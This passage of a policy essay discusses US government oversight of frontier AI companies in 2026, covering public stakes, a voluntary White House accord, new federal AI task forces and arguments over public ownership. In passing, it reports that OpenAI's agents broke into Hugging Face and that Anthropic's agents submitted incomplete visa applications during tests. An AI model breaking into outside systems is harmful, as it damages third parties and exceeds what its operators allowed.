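Officials and companies have also discussed public shareholdings, and OpenAI suggested a stake of 5%. Press reports on Anthropic's listing valued the company at between about $1.3 trillion and almost $2 trillion, so a 5% stake in it would be worth between about $65 billion and almost $100 billion. The public would share in any profits, but a 5% shareholder normally can't choose the board, set safety rules or claim 5% of the chips. The stake could also make officials less willing to regulate the company, because strict rules might reduce the value of the government's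 shares.

In late September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies promised to set up internal controls and use outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promises may be embarrassed but won't have broken the law. The accord's value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they can publish it.

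On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Michael, who made the case against Anthropic, is also a member, so he will help write the recommendations for the whole industry.

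The Force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to send its recommendations to the president. There was no sign of its report by late November 2026. Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and is considering making companies report incidents, according to MeriTalk. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Compulsory reporting would be a modest step, but it would give officials information that they now get only if a company discloses it or someone else discovers the problem.

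On 5 November, the Justice Department added its own task force to protect American AI from foreign governments and criminals. It will work with Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. None of these bodies builds models or directs a company's research.

### Gradual control, public ownership or neither

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, predicted in 2024 that the US government would gradually gain control of AI companies through "soft nationalization". They expected it to add rules, contracts, monitoring and perhaps shareholdings as AI became more important to national security, without needing to take the companies over. Much of what happened in 2026 fits their prediction.

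Gradual control also fits what is known about people and compute. The engineers keep their employer, their pay and their shares, and the chips stay in data centres that already work. The government needs testers, security specialists and lawyers, who are much easier to find than people who have led a frontier training run. In return, it mostly gets the power to forbid things. It can delay a release or demand better security, but it can't easily make a company do excellent work on a project its researchers dislike.

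The Anthropic dispute also shows a danger of relying on many separate powers. Officials can use a power that Congress created for one purpose to win a dispute about something else. Lin found that they had done this, while the appeals court found that they had acted over a contract term. Congress could help both sides by specifying which uses of AI the military may demand, what security a frontier company must have, and when officials may exclude a supplier. A company could then tell in advance which refusals would lose it government work.

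Supporters of public ownership want more than this. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies, and others want the state to own the companies outright. They argue that AI may bring enormous profits and power, that public research and the public's writing helped create it, and that everyone bears the risks. Private shareholders would otherwise keep most of the gains and appoint the people who decide how to use the technology.

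A fund would disturb the companies least, because the staff could carry on under the same managers. The public's control would depend on the fund's voting power. A majority of Anthropic's shares would have cost $650 billion to $1 trillion at the values reported in November, if the government paid the market price. Buying the whole company would cost five to eight times the annual budget of an Apollo-sized project. The government would also take on Anthropic's commitments to buy more than $500 billion of computing.

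Even at that price, the government would get few chips, so it would still depend on Amazon and Google for them. Buying Google would solve that problem, but the government would then also own a search engine, an advertising business and a video site.

A publicly owned AI company could pay more than the civil service if Congress let it set its own salaries. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, has this freedom and has paid its chief executive more than $8 million a year. An AI company would have more trouble replacing the shares that attract engineers to private companies, and persuading people who object to government control to work there. The listing may also have made many of Anthropic's early employees rich enough to leave whenever they like. Public ownership is therefore most realistic if it changes who gets the profits and leaves the laboratory largely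 alone, but then it gives the public less control than its supporters want.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects state control. He has long argued that the United States leads in digital technology because companies could experiment without permission, and that central control of AI would slow innovation and concentrate power in the government. The record of the leading companies supports him on building models, since private competition produced them and no government laboratory has come close to matching them. Meta's recovery and Google's return to the front of the field show how companies that make mistakes lose ground to rivals.

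He is less convincing about the risks. Customers can leave a company whose model writes bad code, but Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's customer when OpenAI's agents broke into it. Competition also gives a company little reason to pay for security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, especially if its competitors don't. Public testing, incident reporting and security rules would deal with these problems without officials having to run a laboratory. They would need little compute and wouldn't require frontier engineers to change employers, though strict vetting would drive some of them away.
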